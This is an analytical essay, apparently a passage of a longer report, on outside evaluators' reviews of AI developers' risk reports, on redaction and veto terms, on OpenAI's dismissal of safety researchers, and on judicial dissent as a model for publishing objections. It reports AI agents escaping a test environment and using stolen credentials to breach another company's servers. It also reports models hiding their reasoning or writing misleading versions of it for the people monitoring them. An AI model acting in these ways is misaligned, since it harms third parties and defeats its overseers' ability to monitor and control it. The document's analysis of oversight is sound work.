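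METR finished two versions of its review because Anthropic intended to revise its report. The original version covers the report as it stood on 27 April. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", so METR moved those two objections from its main list to an appendix.

This gives the developer credit for a correction while keeping the mistake on record. Publishing only the later text could mislead readers, because its summary states that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. Someone who read only that summary and missed a footnote about the expected change would not learn of the miscount. METR recommends that readers use the original. It also promised a further update if Anthropic's actual revisions differed from the expected ones in a way that affected METR's opinions. A publication rule could require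 the same thing, so that a company can't remove an objection from the record by fixing the sentence it refers to.

### The veto Anthropic did not use

Under a nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic checked the May review before publication, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, and Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. METR wanted future checks to cover only redactions.

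Anthropic had allowed METR to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, which gave Anthropic a reason not to use its veto. If the review had never appeared, journalists and other researchers could have asked why, and many would have guessed that it was unfavourable.

A veto may affect what a reviewer writes even if it is never used, and readers cannot tell whether METR softened a sentence to get the text approved. Any such effect seems to have been limited here, since METR's published text called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, exposed a counting error and told readers about the veto.

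That spring, METR accepted terms that gave readers less protection in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims and set a high bar for contesting redactions. These terms may have persuaded cautious companies to take part, but readers cannot treat the finished report as a fair sample, because a company with bad results would have had the most reason to withdraw.

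METR did include a redaction statement in that report, declaring that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to METR's conclusions. The statement is useful, but it covers only removed information, so a reader could not learn from it whether a company had withdrawn or whether METR had decided against making a claim.

The May review had a similar gap. Anthropic had no specific redactions that it wanted METR to assess in the section on automated R&D, but that section relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, most of which the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. An evaluator who checks only redactions can miss larger omissions, because a company does not need to redact facts it never put in its report.

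### New terms in October

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

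Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* while the veto still applied. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, and stated that it had not changed any of its conclusions in the process.

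That last assurance is a good addition to a redaction statement. A developer can change a review without redacting anything, by persuading the reviewer to rewrite a passage, and readers told only that there were no redactions would not know. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made changes and how extensive they were.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October. By then, Anthropic had announced new terms for independent evaluators, which promised more access and replaced the veto with a right to redact. The reviewers had started work before the announcement and did not get the additional access. Two documents METR published on 5 November show how the newer arrangement works in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

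The right to redact still gives a developer a lot of power when the reviewer has seen mostly non-public material, because it covers nearly all of the evidence. Anthropic could therefore prevent METR from showing the reasons for a disagreement, though not from disagreeing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of the November documents, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a capability level meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

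Anthropic set that threshold at dramatically faster progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions in Anthropic's July policy. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Second, it must be plausible that AI's automation of research caused the change, rather than, for example, a faster increase in computing power. Whether the speed-up was above or below 2 therefore mattered a good deal.

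Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

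METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied progress at 1.97 times the old speed, just below the threshold of twice the speed. A year's progress at the old speed would take about 182.5 days at the threshold and a little over 185 days at 1.97 times the speed. Anthropic had no measurement that could reliably detect a difference of less than three days.

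The public sentence was defensible on a literal reading, since the number was below 2 and Anthropic suspected that the true number was lower. But a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was confident it had not passed the threshold, when it had privately written that it might have. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Neither trade secrets nor safety can explain the wording. Writing "roughly two" would not have helped a competitor build anything. This is probably the clearest example in these reviews of the benefit of letting an outsider read the private version, because nobody else outside Anthropic could have compared the two texts. The disagreement was about a single phrase that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

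METR's correction, though, appeared almost twelve weeks after the risk report and sixteen weeks after the date of the models it described. Delays like these matter more as AI speeds up research, because the company may be using a better model by the time the public learns that an earlier one may have crossed a threshold.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

The second November document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how fast Anthropic was progressing by then. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

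Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with checkable results, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR also disclosed that some team members did not share this view.

METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers move faster. METR published this explanation with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

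Readers could still examine one piece of evidence, a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the benchmark tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

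Readers who see only the public figures therefore cannot rule out that progress has barely sped up. METR had further reasons for its estimate of about 2, but readers have to take many of them on trust. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

An estimate of 2 also does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained before AI helped much. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's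 share.

News coverage repeated the conclusion without much of this doubt. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but it shows how a conclusion can lose its qualifications when others report it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

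Anthropic's reason for withholding this material is serious and partly about safety. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing a working method for speeding it up would increase the danger. But the same reason could be given for withholding almost any good evidence on the subject, because competitors who see evidence that a technique speeds up research also learn that the technique works. The reason also coincides exactly with Anthropic's commercial interest. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material would have helped a rival, and METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

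People will also speculate about redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case for rapid progress than the public evidence. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR itself was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together.

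Mowshowitz particularly regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. He would have accepted the redactions if the alternative was no report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without giving the details to other companies, though the public would have to trust the legislators.

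The two episodes of 2026 suggest that a company's veto over a review is a poor predictor of how much it will withhold from readers. Anthropic could have blocked the May review but removed nothing from it. In November it had a weaker power and used it heavily. The most likely reason is that METR was criticising a survey in May, whereas in November it had seen how Anthropic trains its models. As with OpenAI and GPT-5, the evaluator had more to keep secret because it had seen more.

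### Trusting the evidence or trusting METR

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but writes about these questions in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether people could lose control of AI. Cotra also argues that most of the safety claims companies make are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and that in a young field, an expert's confident verdict is worth less than the observations behind it.

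Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it saw, but they should be able to read a report and judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. Cotra expects such reports to help in several ways. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. Independent scientists, who do not profit from faster development, could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also see which evaluators do careful work, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

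Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must let companies protect intellectual property. METR's report on an earlier incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as the report's authors could.

The November assessment fell well short of this standard. Its redactions also suggest a problem with Cotra's case for openness, which is much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about acceleration. Everyone gains if competitors copy a company's good method for monitoring its models, but it is harmful if they copy what makes its research go faster. A single document may contain both kinds of evidence.

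Someone can have enough evidence to disagree with a risk report without seeing all of it. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text, but read the public version and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors in a stock market filing that it might cross the threshold imminently. METR had called it plausible that the July models had crossed it. Cotra's view was firmer but concerned a later date, and other people can check Cotra's reasons against the public figures.

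The writer SE Gyges makes a different criticism, that METR is too dependent on AI companies to be a check on them. If so, better redaction statements would not help much, because the problem would be what METR is willing to conclude. METR does rely on companies for access and free use of their models, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as providers. When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company could also refuse requests for data and edit the evidence out of the review.

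METR answers that its highest priority is for its assessments to be accurate and impartial. It has a conflict-of-interest policy, promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, and runs on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it is hard to argue that METR needs any one company's money. But METR still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which donations cannot buy, and this dependence matters more.

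Anthropic gave METR sole control over the methods and conclusions of the November assessment. McCandlish's remark about the redactions amounts to an admission that this kind of independence does not let outsiders check the work.

METR's record does not fit the strongest form of Gyges's criticism. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published the miscounted survey answer or the comparison between the public and private wording about a factor of 2. Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. One would expect this agreement if the risk really was low, but also if METR criticises the reasoning freely and hesitates to reject the conclusion. A better test would come if METR found a critical issue in a report on a model that Anthropic very much wanted to release.

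Until then, the more evidence METR can publish, the less its dependence will matter. Anyone can check the complaint about the survey, because METR explained the question, the possible answers and the count. A reader who suspected METR of bias could ignore its opinion and still see that "under 50 per cent" does not mean "very unlikely". That reader would have much less evidence for checking the estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast.

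## Objections from company staff: the OpenAI dismissals and Anthropic's internal review

Employees often know more about a new model than an evaluator who has had it for three weeks. They may have trained it, run the first tests and argued with colleagues about the results. They also have more to lose by objecting in public, because the company can dismiss them.

### What happens to an objection at OpenAI

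The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the company's work on the next version to Astra, a new model that was close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The April 2025 version still applied on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold.

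OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can respond to a proposed release by recommending deployment, asking for more testing, or finding the safeguards insufficient and proposing other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without hearing from the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

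OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership could quietly decline to reappoint someone who objects too often. That possibility can make members more careful even if leadership never acts on it.

If three of eight group members think a model's safeguards are too weak, the group can still recommend release, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require a record of who disagreed or why. If the whole group advises waiting and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the internal record would show that disagreement. Employees could learn of it because they may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

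If OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal objection to a release, the public would not necessarily find out. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results, its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property. A rejected objection was not decisive, so OpenAI could omit it and still keep the promise. OpenAI has published its Safety Advisory Group's ratings of some models, including o1-preview, but the ratings do not show whether anyone in the group disagreed.

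Any employee can also raise a concern about how OpenAI is following the framework, and the company promises to investigate possible violations. This process is better suited to reporting broken rules than to disagreeing about how dangerous a model is.

Astra shows why outsiders might want more than this. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. Nobody had set such a standard before, so the group's members could reasonably have disagreed about whether the new safeguards were good enough. Publishing such a disagreement would take OpenAI little extra paperwork, since it already documents the group's reasoning.

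### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, which published its report on the incident in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team. On 12 September, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

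The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

A week later the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They said that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

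Each of them gave a different account of the dismissal. Korbak wrote on social media that OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.

Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not. According to the letter, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

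Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

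OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, but did not disclose the specific violations or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied that it was abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

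These accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could regard something Korbak told METR as a breach of confidentiality while Korbak regarded it as part of the job OpenAI had given him. Whether his dismissal was fair would then depend on what he shared, what the rules were that week and whether anyone had approved it. The public statements don't establish any of these facts. The three also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

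OpenAI has good reasons to be strict about secrets. Details of an unreleased model can help attackers as well as competitors, and a company that cannot rely on its staff may be slower to give evaluators access. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not describing individual cases. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well, but their account is fairly specific, and OpenAI could check parts of it, such as Wang's requests to the IT department.

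Korbak and colleagues do not describe an objection to any particular release, so the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats dissenting opinions. It is better evidence about what OpenAI's staff may now be afraid to do.

### Did the dismissals chill disagreement?

Korbak and colleagues, who no longer work at OpenAI, say that the company used to encourage staff to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that the way it handled the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to do either. Nobody has measured this effect, but even a fair dismissal can cause it. If employees hear that OpenAI dismissed its contact for METR and do not know what he did wrong, the careful ones will avoid anything that looks similar, including conversations that OpenAI wants them to have.

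OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by stating what staff may tell outside evaluators and who can approve it. Korbak and colleagues ask for such rules in their letter. The rules would also protect OpenAI, because an employee who broke them could not easily claim to have misunderstood them.

According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had already signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier before October. Signing a petition is safer than objecting to a particular model, though, because hundreds of people share the risk and nobody has to reveal a test result.

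OpenAI had faced an earlier dispute over staff speech in 2024, when critics objected to exit agreements in which departing employees promised never to disparage the company and could lose vested shares if they refused to sign. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. In 2026, by contrast, former employees were speaking publicly, and they were worried about the staff who remained.

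The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four organisations that will carry out assessments inside the company. However, the access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

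Apollo Research cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction directly affects staff objections. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

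The rule should keep rumours out of Apollo's reports, but it works better for facts than for opinions. Apollo can test an employee's claim that a monitoring system misses certain attacks, but no experiment could confirm a statement like "I advised against this and the chief executive went ahead". To report that objection, Apollo would need to have seen a document recording the advice or to get OpenAI's attestation.

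### The review Anthropic published

Anthropic has published an objection from its own staff at least once. In October 2025, it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of Claude Opus 4, along with two reviews. METR wrote one, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the other.

Ziegler and Hubinger had access to evidence that was not in the report, and their team took part in several rounds of revision. Like METR, they accepted the report's risk rating. They had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence behind the rating, and they suggested improvements for future reports.

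Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting for consensus. This seems wise, because if a company will publish only once everybody agrees, the last person to object holds up the document and will feel pressure to give way. Anthropic also published the review itself, so readers can see the objections in the reviewers' own words rather than relying on a summary by the people they criticised.

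The reviewers probably had much of their influence before the review was published. Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and review process with substantial changes to their account of how a model might cause harm. The process also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The published review therefore contains the objections that remained after Anthropic had acted on others.

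This was an easy case for publication, however. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic expected to face later, Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months, and the reviewers agreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic would have had much more to lose by publishing a review in May 2025 that advised it to hold the model back, and its choice in October does not show that it would have published one.

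Hubinger seems to have kept working at Anthropic after signing the review. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes a public post from September 2026 in which Hubinger, as Anthropic's alignment lead, warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. This is slight evidence against a chilling effect at Anthropic, though a general warning about speed, which the chief executive had also given, is less risky than opposing a release.

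### Objections that reach the public through the press

Most of the people in the Axios article did not give their names. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Internal tests had shown the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

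The public probably would not have learned this from a system card, because the models had not been released. The companies could not edit the sources' account before it appeared, and anonymity gave the sources some protection from dismissal. An anonymous leak can therefore reveal a serious disagreement that a company would prefer to keep private.

But the article is a poor substitute for a signed dissent. "Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Readers cannot tell which model failed which test, whether the sources had reviewed the model themselves, or whether executives had heard their objections and rejected them. Some of the sources may not work for either company. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also cannot judge them by whether their warnings prove correct.

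The companies' replies were just as general. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These measures may be good, but the article contained no objection precise enough for either company to answer.

Staff at both companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make employees' objections more important, since outsiders would have even less chance to examine the models. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a math problem more than 150 years old. OpenAI's framework covers powerful agents that the company deploys only internally. But the company promises public information about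 "major deployments" without specifying whether internal ones count, so staff might object to an internal deployment that the public did not know about.

Leaks can also harm the safety work they are meant to help. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that had raised security concerns. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. A leaker has to decide alone what is safe to reveal, and colleagues who said nothing may come under suspicion.

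If a company agreed to publish written dissents, employees would have permission to speak, and the company could remove dangerous details before publication. Whistleblower law may protect someone who reports a crime, but a researcher who thinks a safety test was too easy usually isn't reporting one. The company could misuse its power to edit, as it could with an outside evaluator's review, so an employee's dissent would also need a redaction statement, which the employee would have to be free to write without the company's approval.

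## Dissenting opinions in courts

Courts have been deciding how to handle internal disagreement for much longer than AI companies have. Some publish every dissent under the dissenter's name, while others never reveal that anyone disagreed.

### Three ways to treat a disagreeing judge

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court vote on each case, and a justice from the majority writes the opinion of the court. Any justice who disagrees can write a dissenting opinion explaining why, and the court publishes it with the judgment. In *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, a lecture she gave while serving on the court, Ginsburg (2007) called this a middle ground between the older British practice and the French one. Under the older British practice, every judge gave a separate opinion, and readers had to put them together to find the result. French courts issue one anonymous judgment and never disclose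 a disagreement.

American justices can also show how strongly they disagree by reading a dissent aloud. The court normally summarises only the majority opinion aloud, so reading out a dissent signals that the justice thinks the decision is gravely wrong. Ginsburg had done this six times in thirteen terms before she did it twice in the term that ended in 2007.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, follows the French pattern. Its judges deliberate in secret and issue one judgment, without dissents or a vote count. The negotiators who designed the original court around 1951 considered allowing dissents but decided against it. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's first statute, recalled that France then proposed a new official, the advocate general, as "a sort of compensation". An advocate general publishes a reasoned opinion before the court decides, and the judges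 may reject it. When they do, readers can compare the judgment with a serious argument for a different result.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used to keep dissents secret, but since 1970 the law has let its judges attach separate opinions to a decision. Judges can do this only for views they argued during the deliberations. The same condition would suit AI reviewers, because it stops a dissenter from surprising colleagues with an objection they had no chance to answer.

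### How dissents improve and correct decisions

Ginsburg thought dissents were valuable partly because they could improve the majority opinion before it was published. She wrote the majority opinion holding that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not constitutionally refuse to admit women. After Justice Antonin Scalia circulated a sharp dissent, she revised her opinion to answer it. She said the published version was "ever so much better than my first draft".

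A draft dissent sometimes persuades enough justices to become the opinion of the court, as happened with one that Ginsburg wrote for herself and one other justice. Louis Brandeis, a justice from 1916 to 1939, would withdraw a dissent if the majority changed its opinion enough, or if he thought the decision would do little harm. A dissent can change the majority's opinion only if the majority reads it before the decision is final. A reviewer who published an objection to an AI release without first showing it to the company would lose the chance to persuade the company beforehand.

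A published dissent can also persuade later readers. Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice, called it an appeal to "the intelligence of a future day". Ginsburg's classic example is *Dred Scott*, the 1857 case in which the court held that Black people whose ancestors had come to the country as slaves could never be American citizens. Justice Benjamin Curtis wrote in dissent that Black people had been citizens of at least five states when the country was founded. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution reversed the ruling. Scalia thought that dissents like this one add to the court's prestige, because they show that at least some justices saw the danger.

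Lilly Ledbetter's case led to a change in the law much sooner. Ledbetter was an area manager at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama. By the end of 1997, the fifteen men in similar jobs earned 15 to 40 per cent more than she did. A jury found that Goodyear had probably paid her less because of her sex. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. The majority held that an employee had to challenge each pay decision within 180 days, and that Ledbetter had waited too long.

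Ginsburg explained in her dissent why that deadline did not fit the way people discover unequal pay. The gap often grows slowly, and an employee may not know what her colleagues earn. She will probably lose for lack of evidence if she sues early, but the deadline will have passed by the time her evidence is strong. Ginsburg wrote that Congress should correct the court's reading of the law. Members of Congress responded within days, and the House passed a bill that July, but the White House threatened a veto. In January 2009, under a new president, the bill became law as the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which restarts the 180 days with each unequal pay cheque. The Gallagher Law Library (2011) noted that two years later Ginsburg was still giving the case as an example of a dissent that sparked action.

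Ginsburg identified a specific fault that Congress had the power to fix. A published objection to an AI release would likewise need a reader who could act on it, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's board.

### The authority of a single voice

Courts that forbid dissents do so largely to protect their authority. Ginsburg said that people in countries with this tradition think a single anonymous judgment makes the law look stable. She partly agreed, and thought the Supreme Court's 1954 opinion declaring school segregation unconstitutional carried extra weight because all nine justices signed it. She also followed Brandeis's advice that it is often more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. Some frequent dissenters have doubts too. In *The Value of Dissent*, Bumatay (2024), a federal appeals judge who had written more than 50 dissents, asked whether they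 helped shape the law or added to the country's divisions.

Some evidence suggests that dissents weaken rulings. The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*, by the political scientist Daniel Naurin, suggests that people who hear of a split vote may question whether the judges got the law and the facts right. Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen studied the European and Inter-American human rights courts, which depend on governments to carry out their rulings, and found that governments were less likely to comply when a judge had dissented. For example, a member of Britain's House of Lords attacked a 2005 European ruling by pointing out that five of the 17 judges had dissented and calling their opinions more convincing. The pattern doesn't prove that dissents cause defiance, since a controversial case may produce both.

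Little of this applies to an AI release. A court needs the losing side to obey its ruling, but a company doesn't need anyone's obedience to release a model. If a published objection makes a hospital less confident in the company's safety claims, that may be the right reaction. The argument is stronger against dissent inside a government testing institute, because companies can often ignore the institute's advice and would find that easier if they could quote one of its own staff against it.

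### The judicial trilemma

Publishing votes may also affect how judges decide. The scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack describe the problem as a "judicial trilemma". They argue that a court can have at most two of the following in full:

- Independence, which means that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law.
- Accountability, which means that someone has a check on the judges, usually by deciding whether to reappoint them.
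- Transparency, which means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

Suppose a government can reappoint its judge every six years and the court publishes each judge's vote. A judge who votes against her government gives it a reason to replace her, and she knows this when she votes. These rules make the court accountable and transparent, but they put her independence at risk.

A court could protect a judge from retaliation by her government by keeping votes secret. If her government disliked a judgment, it couldn't tell whether she had supported it and would have no clear reason to punish her, but the court would give up transparency. Alternatively, the court could publish votes and appoint judges for a single long term. Her government would then see that she had voted against it but couldn't affect her job, so the court would give up accountability.

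| Court | Judges' terms | Individual positions | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Life | Public | Accountability |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | One 12-year term | Public if a judge writes separately | Accountability |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | One nine-year term | Public | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
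| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Some independence |

Germany limited its judges to a single term in the same reform that allowed separate opinions, so they never had to publish a dissent and then ask politicians for another term. The trilemma describes a pressure that some judges will resist, and that exists only if judges care about reappointment.

The European Court of Human Rights published dissents both before and after it ended renewable terms in 2010, so it offers a useful test of whether the prospect of reappointment affects what judges write. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges wrote more separate opinions after the change. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges also became less likely to vote in favour of their own states.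 The change applied immediately to sitting judges, so these shifts are hard to attribute to governments appointing braver people.

Secrecy seems to give weaker protection. *Shaping the Bench* (2024), a working paper on reappointments to the EU court, found that secret voting did not stop governments from dropping judges over their ideology. Governments may learn a judge's views in other ways. Governments still reappointed most judges, and the published version of the paper reports that a judge's influence on the court also mattered.

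Critics have also questioned whether the three values are the right ones, and whether secure tenure always protects judges. De Búrca (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, reports that the legal scholar Gleider Hernández would add a fourth value, the authority of the court as a whole. Naurin and Stiansen's findings support including it, since even a court with independent judges and public votes might lose compliance because its disagreements are visible. Guim (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, points out that life tenure can make a judge a more tempting target. A government may wait out a judge who will soon leave, but it may find it worth a political fight to replace one who would otherwise stay for life.

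### Why judges with secure jobs still stay silent

Federal judges in the United States have life tenure, so nobody can refuse to renew their appointments. They still often choose not to dissent when they disagree. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, call this "dissent aversion" and explain it by comparing the drawbacks and benefits of dissenting for a judge.

A judge has to write the majority opinions that colleagues assign, but a dissent is optional extra work. It also makes work for the majority's author, who may have to revise the opinion to answer it. Colleagues may resent this and be less willing to join the dissenter's opinions later. In return, dissenters might influence the law, improve their reputation, or enjoy saying what they think.

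Dissenting should be a greater burden in the federal courts of appeals, where judges usually sit in panels of three, than in the Supreme Court. An appeals judge wrote about 54 majority opinions a year, while a justice wrote eight to ten. The dissent rates fit this prediction. At least one justice dissented in 62 per cent of Supreme Court cases, while appeals judges dissented in 2.6 per cent of all their cases and 7.8 per cent of those with a published opinion. Nine judges are more likely to disagree than three, but Epstein and colleagues calculated that the larger number would only about double the dissent rate.

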